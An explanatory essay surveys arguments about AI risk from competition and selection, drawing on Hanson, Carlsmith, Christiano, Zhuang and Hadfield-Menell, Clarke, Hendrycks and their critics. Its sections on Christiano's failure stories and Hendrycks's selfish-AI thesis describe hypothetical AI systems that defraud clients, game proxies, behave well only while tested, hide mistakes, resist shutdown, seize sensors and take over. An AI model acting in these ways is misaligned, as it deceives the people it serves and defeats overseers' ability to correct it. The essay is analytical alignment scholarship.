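Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gave his assumptions at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He also described a less desolate aftermath, in which a lineage leaves a tiny fraction of its resources with settlers who stay put, and loses almost no ground at the front. Those settlers could repopulate the region behind the front and hold it, because he assumed that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading one. On these assumptions, a lineage that cared a little about something besides speed might fill most of the space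 behind the front, whereas Alexander claims that competition would not leave humanity even one galaxy.

### Who would sign?

Hanson's account of the race only partly fits the common description of a tragedy in which every colonist would prefer to go slower. In 2008, he wrote that some "personalities" might be happy to lose because winning requires giving up too much, while others might want to win no matter what they have to give up. After enough generations, the model predicts that colonists at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there. An agreement to slow down might therefore have everyone's support before the first launch but no support at the front a million years later.

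In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems. He said that people too often conflate them and that *Meditations on Moloch* does not adequately separate them. The first is negative-sum competition, in which every participant would prefer some available alternative to the result. The second is that some agents may be at a disadvantage because of what they value, even if nobody is caught in a trap.

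To see why negative-sum competition is easier to fix, suppose 100 empty galaxies lie between two civilizations. The settlers want to fill galaxies with happy people. Their rival is an AI system whose only goal is to turn matter into paperclips. Each can expand slowly, or expand faster by burning 40% of every galaxy it reaches as fuel. If both choose the same speed, they reach 50 galaxies each. If only one expands faster, it reaches 90. The table shows how many galaxies' worth of usable matter each has at the end, with the settlers' number first.

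| | Paperclip maker goes slowly | Paperclip maker burns |
|---|---|---|
| **Settlers go slowly** | 50, 50 | 10, 54 |
| **Settlers burn** | 54, 10 | 30, 30 |

Each side does better by burning, whatever the other does, so both burn and end with 30. Both would rather have 50, even though they disagree completely about what galaxies are for. A promise to go slowly would not be enough, since breaking it raises the cheat's total from 50 to 54. If they set up an enforcer that takes 25 galaxies' worth of matter from anyone who burns, going slowly becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Both sides would vote for the enforcer, and it would never have to take anything because neither would burn.

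This example replaces the paperclip maker with agents that have what Carlsmith calls locust-like values. They care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. They have no later use for the matter, so for simplicity their score below is the amount they burn. The settlers' scores do not change.

| | Locusts go slowly | Locusts burn |
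|---|---|---|
| **Settlers go slowly** | 50, 0 | 10, 36 |
| **Settlers burn** | 54, 0 | 30, 20 |

Both sides burn again, but the locusts would now refuse an agreement to go slowly, because it would take them from 20 to 0. They value the burned fuel that the paperclip maker regards as waste. A penalty of 25 would not stop them either, because burning alone would still leave them with 11. The penalty would have to exceed 36, and somebody stronger would have to impose it against their will. Carlsmith compares restraint towards a locust to cooperating with a program that always defects, which gains you nothing.

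The settlers might still strike a different bargain, giving the locusts 55 galaxies in return for keeping out of the other 45. The settlers would end with 45 instead of 30, and the locusts would burn 22 galaxies' worth instead of 20. So the waste in an arms race can give even these enemies a reason to negotiate. But the settlers would have to accept the burning of more than half the galaxies, and they would need a border that holds. In an email exchange with the programmer Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson wrote that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the rest grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Easy defence of settled oases does not help much here, because the race is for empty ones.

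This is why Carlsmith's remedy for locusts is to stop anyone from creating them or to stop them from growing powerful, which he also finds frightening. This remedy might only work for a limited time. Hanson argued in 2008 that a strong central government could overrun early deviants while the economy near Earth was still growing quickly. Once that growth slowed and the frontier was far enough away, the centre could no longer influence it with threats or rewards.

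Alexander's examples include both traps and contests. Countries in an arms race would mostly sign a verifiable agreement to stop, and so would the couples with second jobs. But he also discusses cancer, where cells that put their resources into copying themselves take over the body, and the immune system kills them. The rats are harder to classify. Those who still want to compose would agree to limit foraging, but he doesn't say whether the sect that gave up art misses it.

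A group that refuses to sign an agreement to limit competition will not necessarily win. Alexander describes Quiverfull, a movement of Christians who think God wants them to have as many children as possible, and who would therefore reject a limit on family size. The movement calculates that if it began with 2% of the population and averaged eight children per family while everyone else had two, it would make up half the population within three generations. But Alexander also cites an estimate that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate only 1.6 of the eight would stay, too few to replace their parents. Selection can favour a desire for growth only if the desire passes to the next generation.

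Locusts are hypothetical. Carlsmith admitted that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the worst possible competitor, since the process that produces real competitors may never produce that one. He also came to regret the word "locust" because it makes the agents sound like pests, when they might need to be superintelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. But he thinks the worry applies even if agents don't begin as complete locusts. If wanting power for its own sake gives even a small advantage, selection would push agents in that direction.

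If so, a trap that everyone wants to leave could become a contest that some want to win. A company may reluctantly cut its research budget to survive a price war, then promote the managers who were best at cutting. Twenty years later, its directors may not want the old budget back, even if every competitor offers to restore theirs. In that case, nobody would sign an agreement that every company would once have signed, even though none of them wanted a contest when the price war started.

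Even complete locusts might gain little advantage over competitors with good values. On his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman had already imagined "Locusts" racing "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy people, and asked how large the Locusts' advantage would be. Carlsmith says it is unknown whether burning resources so wastefully would give them any. An advantage would contradict the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage.

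### Losing the job and keeping the say

Carlsmith thinks that in the long run something else will be more efficient than biological humans at almost every job, including jobs such as priest and poet that people expect to reserve for other people. If a good future requires human labour to stay important to the economy, it will need severe limits on competition. But he doesn't think human values must lose as well, because he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about.

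Suppose you hire a guard to protect your children while they sleep. The guard does the work, but your concern for your children directs it. They are safe even if neither you nor they could do the guard's job. Similarly, a ninety-year-old with a good pension can have a house built to her taste even if she can't lift a brick. In the future Carlsmith describes, everyone has a highly competitive AI assistant that earns money, fights and defends property for them, and they spend the proceeds on whatever they care about.

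Hanson's uploads have values of their own, so when employers choose the cheapest capable worker, they also choose whose values will become common. If AI systems did the work for human owners, competition could replace one system with a better one every month while the owners and their wishes stayed the same. The biological humans in *The Age of Em* are partly in the position of those owners, since they earn no wages and live on investments that uploads make productive.

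People can live as owners only if they own something, and anyone who lives on wages alone would lose their income along with their job. Savings and a tax, which Hanson suggested for an upload economy, could address that problem here too without making anyone employable again.

Owners could also be at a disadvantage because of what they value. People who want to protect biological humans must use resources to supply them with air, food and a tolerable climate, while a competitor with nothing fragile to protect can put those resources into growth. Carlsmith lists this as one way good values might lose even when the agents serving them work as well as any others.

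He is not sure that labour and values can be separated as neatly as his picture requires. An assistant that earns, fights and negotiates for someone for thirty years will have many chances to influence what that person wants. His picture also assumes that the assistant actually works for its owner.

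## How do AI systems that optimize proxies lead to a bad future?

Carlsmith's owners can live well without working only while their AI assistants serve them. Christiano's *What failure looks like*, written in March 2019, describes what might happen if AI systems do not serve people. He expected a more gradual catastrophe than the one he thought most people picture, in which a single malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In his account, companies, governments and households hand their work to many AI systems. In Part I, those systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. In Part II, some of them seek influence. He called these "the most important problems if we fail to solve intent alignment".

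In the comments on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai listed disasters that the post had left out. In one, groups of people settle space with the help of AI systems, and each group builds its own utopia, some of which are terrible. Christiano replied that this was a separate problem and that he was describing only a failure of intent alignment.

### Getting what you measure

Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his reactions. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder. No quick result shows whether he has reached the right answer, so you need to understand the question yourself. Christiano gives other examples. Trial and error works better for raising people's reported life satisfaction than for helping them live good lives, and better for increasing their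 wealth on paper than for increasing their real control over resources.

Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to help much more with goals that people can measure. Institutions already favour such goals. Companies now make profits largely by selling people things they want, but he thought that AI systems seeking more profit would eventually get most of it by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Shareholders would have plenty of money on paper, but if one of them paid to clean up a river, her AI advisers might find it easier to convince her that the river was clean than to clean it.

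For a while people would notice such problems and fix them by choosing better measures or banning the worst practices. But as the economy became more complicated, they would need AI systems to do the fixing too, and those systems would also pursue measurable goals. Christiano doubted that everyone would ever agree at one moment that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and thoughtful people could disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In the end, human reasoning would have little effect on where society went.

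The account gives little explanation of how optimizing proxies leads to a bad future. It does not establish that measures must diverge from what people want faster than people can fix the measures.

### A model with something left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020) analyzes when an incomplete goal does harm. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and a human principal's utility U(s) rises with each one. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with each attribute, so once resources are used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i. The principal cannot list everything she cares about, so she gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J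 < L. The robot then keeps changing the world to push the proxy as high as resources allow.

Two attributes are enough to see what happens. The owner of a news site cares about how long readers stay, x, and how well informed they are, y. Her utility is x + y. She can measure x but not y. Each extra point of either costs twice as much as the one before, and she has 20 units of resources, so

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

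The formula comes from the philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, which applies it to happiness and beauty. Neither score can fall below 0. The site starts with 3 points on each, and the owner tells an AI system to maximize x.

| What the AI system does | Reading time, x | Readers' knowledge, y | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spends the unused resources on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
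| Gives up one point of y | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gives up another | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Gives up the last | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The best the owner could have had is about 6.64, with both scores at 3.32. The AI system gets close to that early on, but it keeps going and leaves her worse off than when she started. It continues because, as long as y is above its minimum, it can lower y slightly and spend the freed resources on x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the same argument to any number of attributes. Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum.

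The owner's loss depends on how low y can fall. Suppose readers can end up misinformed, so that y can fall to −5. The AI system would then gain another 0.07 points of reading time, and the owner's utility would drop to about −0.7. If y could fall to −100, her utility would be about −96, even though x can never rise above 4.33.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran a similar example with four attributes of a content feed: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity, and community well-being. Whichever two they put in the proxy, the feed eventually became worse overall than it was at the start.

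Their second theorem gives a condition for unlimited losses. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good is compact. A compact set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy will push utility below any given level, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds.

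Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low. If the news site had started with 2 points of each attribute, the owner's utility would have risen from 4 to 4.25, even though the condition holds. It is too strong because it doesn't hold whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still do harm in such a world.

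He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and any feasible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. The news site meets this condition when it starts with 3 points of each attribute but not when it starts with 2. When the condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing.

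Neth's condition assumes most of the conclusion, but people can judge case by case whether it holds. Most people would not give up all accuracy in the news for the most entertaining news possible, and they would reject similar trades for many other things that are hard to measure. It remains uncertain whether a real AI system would ever push a proxy that far. The theorem describes where the process ends but doesn't give its speed, and the model includes no rivals, accidents or regulators to interrupt it. One concern in the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was how far the results apply to real settings.

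The principal can also change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that she can reach the best state if she keeps rewriting it to cover the attributes where extra resources would do the most good and those where they would do the least, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. Neth points out that she would then have to measure every attribute, and she only used a proxy because she couldn't. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping optimizing when things start getting worse. That requires only a general sense of whether life is improving and an AI system that lets people switch it off. In Part I of Christiano's account, people gradually lose that sense.

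### Why people might not stop it

Nobody has to die in Part I, so it is a permanent disaster only if people cannot reverse it. Sam Clarke thought Christiano had not explained why they couldn't, and offered five reasons in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020).

Some of the reasons it is hard to stop using a harmful AI system are familiar from other technologies. A police chief who stops using a cheap but biased prediction system may see reported crime rise and lose his job. Companies that profit from AI systems will lobby to keep them, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million on lobbying in the United States in 2019. People will also honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the systems will be improving the statistics they would use to check. Society can also become dependent on the systems. If AI does the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools will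 close, and after a generation nobody will be able to take the work back.

Clarke's last reason is that the AI systems might resist. A system that must minimize complaints to the police by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but a ten-year propaganda campaign would be no use to it. A more general system with longer-term goals might run such a campaign, divide its opponents, or cut funding for research into replacements.

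Clarke's precedent is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were its only inhabitants. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns, because other tribes had them and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade with the British made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 alone, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 the Māori had lost much of their say over the country's future.

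Clarke called his precedents far from decisive, and suggested looking for cases in which the same pressures did not lead to permanent loss. The New Zealand case also fits Part I imperfectly, because the British were pursuing their own aims, more like the influence-seekers of Part II, rather than optimizing a badly chosen measure on behalf of the Māori. But it shows how a whole people can lose its independence through a series of trades, each sensible for the tribe that made it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, thought that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect permanent loss. He also doubted that every biased algorithm belonged in the story, since some might still be better than the biased people they replaced.

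Clarke found it just as unclear how bad the result would be. People might slowly die out, as some insects do today, without anyone intending it. They might live without disease or ageing but spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds. They might be better off than now but control only 1% of the resources humanity could have reached, or AI systems might pursue proxies good enough to give them worthwhile lives. Clarke thought Christiano had something like the 1% scenario in mind. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, counting the chance that people succeed. He put the loss close to 100% if they failed as badly as possible.

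### Systems that seek influence

In Part II, the trouble starts in training. Machine learning tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence will also score well if it understands that good scores are how it gets more influence, just as a future embezzler may work hard for years to become treasurer. (How far this makes misaligned AI a product of selection is a question in its own right.)

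Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seeking would appear. One reason for worry is that influence is useful for many goals, while the goal the designers intended is a narrow target. A reason for reassurance is that training changes a system in small steps, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is clever enough to fake it. But he thought that at a later stage, a slightly stronger drive for influence might improve the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it.

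AI systems that seek influence would be hard to weed out. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get responsibility. Inspectors can catch a system that is pretending only if they have information it lacks. Once AI systems are smarter than people, the inspectors will have to be AI systems too, and some of them may also be seeking influence.

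For a long time, influence-seekers would make themselves useful by earning money for their owners, giving sensible advice and trying to make people happy. Occasionally one would misbehave. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a police system might resist being switched off. People would learn from these cases, but if they handled the small failures well, they might never get a medium-sized warning.

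Eventually society would depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together, an event Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. It might begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would break down, putting others in situations their training never covered, and those would fail too. Influence-seekers that had behaved well because it benefited them would now gain more by taking control of what is left. Humans could also lose control without any destruction, for example if a general gave an order and the automated army ignored it.

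### Who controls the army

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, took Part I of *What failure looks like* to mean that people would survive but become irrelevant. In a comment on the work, Shulman partly blamed Christiano's wording, which he argued misled readers into thinking that no robot army would seize control. In his view, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or seek influence must end up controlling or creating military force that even a united humanity cannot beat, and they then take everything humanity owns.

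This matters because ownership depends on someone enforcing it. If soldiers and police still obey people, a government that realizes its factories are working against it can send someone to shut them down. People might hesitate for all the reasons Clarke gives, but they would still be able to do it.

Christiano agreed about Part II, where he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. He disagreed about Part I because he thought that people could probably train AI systems not to kill anyone, and that the harder problem was noticing damage too complicated for humans to understand. He still expected a robot takeover, perhaps about a year later, and conceded that Part I was misleading about how long its world would last. He had focused on that period because it contained the last chances to prevent the disaster.

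Shulman doubted that this in-between world could last. If people had fairly well aligned AI systems, they would use them to build better ones and undo much of the earlier manipulation. If they had lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly everything. The only stable mixture he described was geographical. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's robot army remained under human control.

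If Shulman is right, people either repair their AI systems or lose control of them during Part I. Christiano was fairly hopeful about the repairs and thought the most typical outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### A world with excellent sensors

Two years later, Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) described such a disaster in much more detail. The failure is "outer" because the fault lies in the measure that people use in training. The AI systems learn to do exactly what training rewards, but it rewards the wrong things.

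The story begins with a boom in which AI systems design factories, invest money, write code and plan the purchase of military drones. Before long, people can no longer judge a factory design by looking at it, so they judge by results. Their bank balances rise, the products sell, and the cities survive in war games. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives reasons why people might fall behind like this. Each system has seen far more data about its own subject than any human has, the systems think quickly, and there are very many of them. People may also automate the learning needed to use AI in a new field.

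The early failures are ones people can understand. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw the money. A factory conspires with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it stay positive.

Designers make sensible repairs. They penalize a system if anyone later discovers fraud, so it learns to avoid whatever people will eventually recognize as fraud. They add satellites to check on the city, hire people to audit the auditors, and train the systems to predict the readings of hundreds of cameras and other sensors. This works for years. When criminals use drones to steal and kidnap, new surveillance and new rules make it possible to trace the attacks, and the cities become safe again. Nobody understands how the rules work, but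 anyone can see that no one is dying, and people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

Some frightened people train watchdog systems to explain what might go wrong. At first the warnings lead to real changes, but later the watchdogs always find something scary to report, and people can't tell real dangers from invented ones. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate in a way humans would follow. A country could still shut everything down, but it forecasts that it would become militarily irrelevant if it did so without China.

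By this point, the AI systems' only task is to make sure no trouble ever appears in the records. They prevent any disaster that a camera would catch. Eventually they take over the cameras, because that is more reliable. Machines break into the sensors or destroy them, seize the data centres, and permanently replace the records with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

Better sensors could not have prevented this, because people could improve a sensor only by thinking of a danger it would miss, and they did so too slowly to keep up. Unlike the news site's owner, who leaves out one attribute she could have named, these people keep adding to the proxy and still fail because they don't know what is missing.

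Christiano's story makes the alignment problem harder and society more competent than he expected, and he placed it around the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on such points. The story takes place over roughly three years, while he guessed the real transition might take three to thirty, and a longer one would give people more time to find a solution. He thought a real society might fall apart much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere and people shouting at each other. He also assumed every system keeps trying to make things look good to people. If some of them had hidden goals, as in Part II, they would probably cause trouble sooner, and extra sensors would do much less to stop them.

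### An agent that fails its principal

The client in these stories is defrauded because his adviser isn't trying to do what he wants. It can predict that he will be furious when he finds out about the Ponzi scheme, and it invests his money in it anyway. Similarly, a faithful watchdog would explain the danger as well as it could, and a faithful army would obey the general. There is also plenty of competition in these stories, since nobody dares to slow down alone and investors rush in because they are afraid of missing out, but it doesn't cause the fraud.

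The upload stories involve no betrayal of this kind. Hanson's lawyers act on their own preferences, and Bostrom's uploads get the modules they pay for, so more loyalty or honesty would not change either outcome.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes value alignment as a principal–agent problem, economists' term for the trouble that can arise when one person delegates work to another. Between people, the trouble may come from conflicting interests or from one side knowing more than the other. The paper argues that an AI system has no inherent conflict with people, because its values are just the objectives they program into it, and that conflict arises because nobody can write those objectives down completely. This account fits the news site and most of Part I, but not Part II, where a system's real aims may differ from anything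 its designers wrote.

Some of Christiano's examples are harder to classify. The advisers who deceive the shareholder about the river fail to serve her. But an AI system that manipulates customers for owners who want profit at any price does what they want, like Hendrycks's agents whose only rule is not to get caught. Christiano attributes both cases to the same failure, yet making the second system more obedient would not help the customers.

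## Is misaligned AI itself a product of selection?

Christiano's influence-seekers first appear during training, which *What failure looks like* compares with competitive economies and natural ecosystems. All three can produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Christiano did not think it mattered how the trial and error works. It could happen inside one computer, or in an economy where engineers repeatedly adjust an automated company and keep the changes that earn more.

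If he is right, selection may produce both the AI adviser that defrauds its client and the upload that gives up its leisure. Whether the two are the same problem depends on what selection acts on, for which there are three candidates.

| Selection acts on | What varies | What carries over | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's parameters, during training | The settings of the numbers that determine how the model behaves | Each step starts from the settings that the last step left | A good score on the training objective |
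| Models, when developers and customers choose among them | Goals, abilities, price, manners, safeguards | Code, parameters, data and training methods, and habits copied from rival models | Release, sales and continued use |
| Firms and states that use AI | How much they delegate to AI, and under what rules | Routines that they keep and others imitate | Profit, market share or military victory |

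### Selection inside training

Most training repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score, then makes those changes. Behaviour that scores well survives, as in natural selection. But there is usually only one set of parameters at a time, so no rivals compete, and each change is chosen by calculation.

Training can still produce behavior nobody wanted, even when customers and rival firms play no part. *Rogue AIs*, a chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The agent never finished the race. It circled three targets that it could hit repeatedly, crashing and setting its boat on fire, and scored more than it would have by following the course.

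In another OpenAI experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters from nearby objects, although they were rewarded only for staying hidden. *Rogue AIs* suggests that an AI system might come to want an intermediate step like this for its own sake, as people who first want money for what it buys can end up wanting the money itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) is the usual source for the broader idea that training can produce a system with goals of its own. The program that training finds may itself search for ways to reach some goal, and that goal may differ from the one the designers intended.

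### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks considers accounts like this fragile because they depend on something going wrong in training. He wants a reason to expect trouble even if some developers train their systems well. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become the dominant force in AI development. The most influential AI systems would then be selfish, because somebody would build less considerate systems and these would outcompete the considerate ones.

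He thinks AI easily meets the conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness. He expects many AI systems rather than one, because armies, companies and households need different things. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse older designs, data and training environments, so it resembles its predecessors. And users will adopt some models more widely than others. Evolution could also be fast, because it proceeds by generations rather than years, and he imagines millions of AI generations within one human lifetime.

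He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, does this without malice when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. An AI system that takes over a job and leaves a worker unemployed also counts as selfish, even if it doesn't know what a human is.

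He predicts that useful systems will spread, but so will systems that only seem useful. He also predicts that systems will tend to spread if they gain resources and influence or are hard to switch off. Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to book rooms and another to run the pharmacy, the payroll and the ambulances. When the budget shrinks, the hospital cancels the room-booking system because that is the one it can manage without. After many such decisions in many hospitals, most of the remaining systems are ones that hospitals are afraid to cancel, even if no system tried to survive.

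Deception could spread too. Volkswagen installed software that made its cars run more cleanly during emissions tests, and an AI system that recognizes a test could similarly behave well until the test ends. If AI systems could rewrite their own values, Hendrycks expects those that care only about spreading to displace those that care about anything else. Such systems would resemble Carlsmith's locusts, except that they would have started as ordinary software.

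### Why AI might not be kind to humans

Animals and people often help one another, so Hendrycks asks whether the same causes would make AI systems help us. One cause is reciprocity, where animals help those who can return the favour or who have a good reputation. Reciprocity could lead AI systems to help humans while we have something to offer, but he thinks that once they are far more capable, they would have as little reason to cooperate with us as we have to cooperate with ravens.

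Kinship is another cause. Biologists use Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping relatives spreads when

r × b > c

where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the benefit to the one that receives help and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so helping pays if it does the sibling more than twice as much good as it costs. Hendrycks argues that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AI, whereas AI systems would be close relatives of one another. Kin selection would therefore make them favour their own kind. He doesn't say how to measure r here, though, and a model that has learned from billions of pages of human writing shares more information with people than its lack of genes suggests.

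Competition between groups can also favour altruism, since a tribe whose members make sacrifices for one another may defeat a tribe whose members don't. But a group of AI systems gains nothing from human members who don't contribute to it.

Very intelligent AI systems might instead work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this is reassuring only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI systems act on them. An AI system convinced it should maximize total pleasure might decide that digital minds use energy better than people do.

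These arguments are strongest once AI systems no longer need people. While people still decide which models to copy, the models that treat people well may be the most likely to be copied.

### Breeders

The most detailed reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, which produced meek, obedient animals. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in a broad sense, then predicts traits that only blind selection, with nobody choosing, tends to produce.

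The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, makes the disagreement easier to see. Let z be a trait, w the number of copies that each model leaves, and Δz the change in the trait between a model and its copies. A bar marks an average. The average trait then changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term measures whether models with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures changes made during copying.

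Suppose there are twenty models, and ten of them hide their mistakes. If customers can't tell, and think these models are better, each of the ten might leave three copies while each honest model leaves two. The share that hides mistakes then rises from 50% to 60%. If developers notice and allow the dishonest models only one copy each, the share falls to 33%. Even if customers prefer the dishonest models and each leaves three copies, the share falls to 40% if developers retrain a third of those copies to be honest. The conditions for natural selection hold in all three cases, so knowing that they hold isn't enough to predict whether dishonesty will spread.

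Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeders. A company under competitive pressure selects whatever keeps it in business, which may not be what its managers would choose freely. He therefore counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection, even though people make every decision. It may also be too late to select against a trait once a society depends on the systems that have it.

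Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, although early predictions said companies would cut corners. Hendrycks cites a 95% fall in deaths in US commercial aviation over twenty years, but as evidence for regulation. Whether competition or regulation made flying safer, people learned about the failures because planes crashed. No one would trace a crash to a model that hides its mistakes well, so customers and regulators have less to punish.

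Boudry and Friederich concede that modern AI is opaque and has so many uses that regulators may not foresee every danger. They reply that plant breeders managed for centuries without understanding inheritance, although some of their potatoes were poisonous. But an AI system, unlike a plant, may behave differently when its developers are watching. If it does, they will reward whatever looks honest to them.

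Boudry and Friederich consider this possibility and call the argument for it potentially circular, since a system would already need to be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders. They add that a Darwinian explanation requires selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and stopping it. These objections work well against the claim that selection among models creates selfishness from nothing. They are weaker if training sometimes produces a selfish system for other reasons, as Christiano feared, because developers could then release and copy it without knowing it was selfish. Boudry and Friederich leave that possibility open and say only that natural selection would not be the cause.

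### Exact copies and borrowed ideas

Natural selection needs variation as well as accurate copying. Cells make about one error in every 100,000 units of DNA before they proofread and repair the copy, while a computer can copy a model without any errors. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask where the variation among AI systems would come from, and complain that Hendrycks gives no clear answer. Selection couldn't act on a million identical copies of one model, but developers and users alter models all the time. Exact copying is a reason to doubt that AI systems will gradually become selfish by accident, but it doesn't prevent selection among the versions that people make.

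They add that AI companies borrow heavily from one another, so there are no clearly separate lineages as there are among most animals. Borrowing can also speed up the spread of a trait. When TikTok's short, addictive videos succeeded, rival apps added their own, so the format spread without TikTok displacing them.

### Going feral

All sides agree that AI systems would probably become dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". They think it might not lead to blind selection, because intelligent systems could plan their own evolution. But that would do little to protect humans, since the systems would be planning for their own purposes.

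Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), worry that this could happen soon. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without that control. In Tierra, an experiment that is an example of an ecosystem, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time in a sealed environment. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of the parasites.

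They also doubt that domestic animals are a good precedent. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their argument that farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour, which hardly affect whether a farmer can control them. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which does affect control. Once a company releases a model that anyone can copy and modify, platforms may select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

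Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Dogs also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, which made them more varied. If a platform breeds addictive AI, he would blame the platform, as he would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes. He also notes that chess programs became much stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This comparison doesn't help him much, because he and Friederich write that a chess program doesn't know what it is or how people trained it, and that developers will probably want advanced AI systems to know these things.

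They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think it moves towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans still choose the tests.

If some AI systems go feral, they could be difficult to remove, because any imperfect method leaves behind the systems best at evading it, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the evolvable-AI researchers therefore want absolute, centralized human control over AI reproduction. Boudry also supports strict precautions and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently, and he expects well-behaved AI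 systems to help the defenders.

### Which harms would faithful agents prevent?

Hendrycks defines selfishness by which traits spread, not by disobedience. Under the diagnostic test, the harm in some of his examples would therefore remain even if every agent were faithful, while in others it would not.

A system may deceive its testers, convince its owner that it is more useful than it is, or pursue a goal of its own that it picked up in training. Faithful agents would prevent the resulting harm, so these are cases of misalignment, even if training or the market explains why such systems exist and why there are so many copies of them.

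Other harms would remain even if AI systems did what they were asked. Hendrycks discusses Xiaoice, a Chinese companion service that acts as a digital girlfriend for single men. A companion that never argues and always obeys might leave its user less able to live with another person. Such a system would also make addictive videos for a company that wants them, and it can replace a worker.

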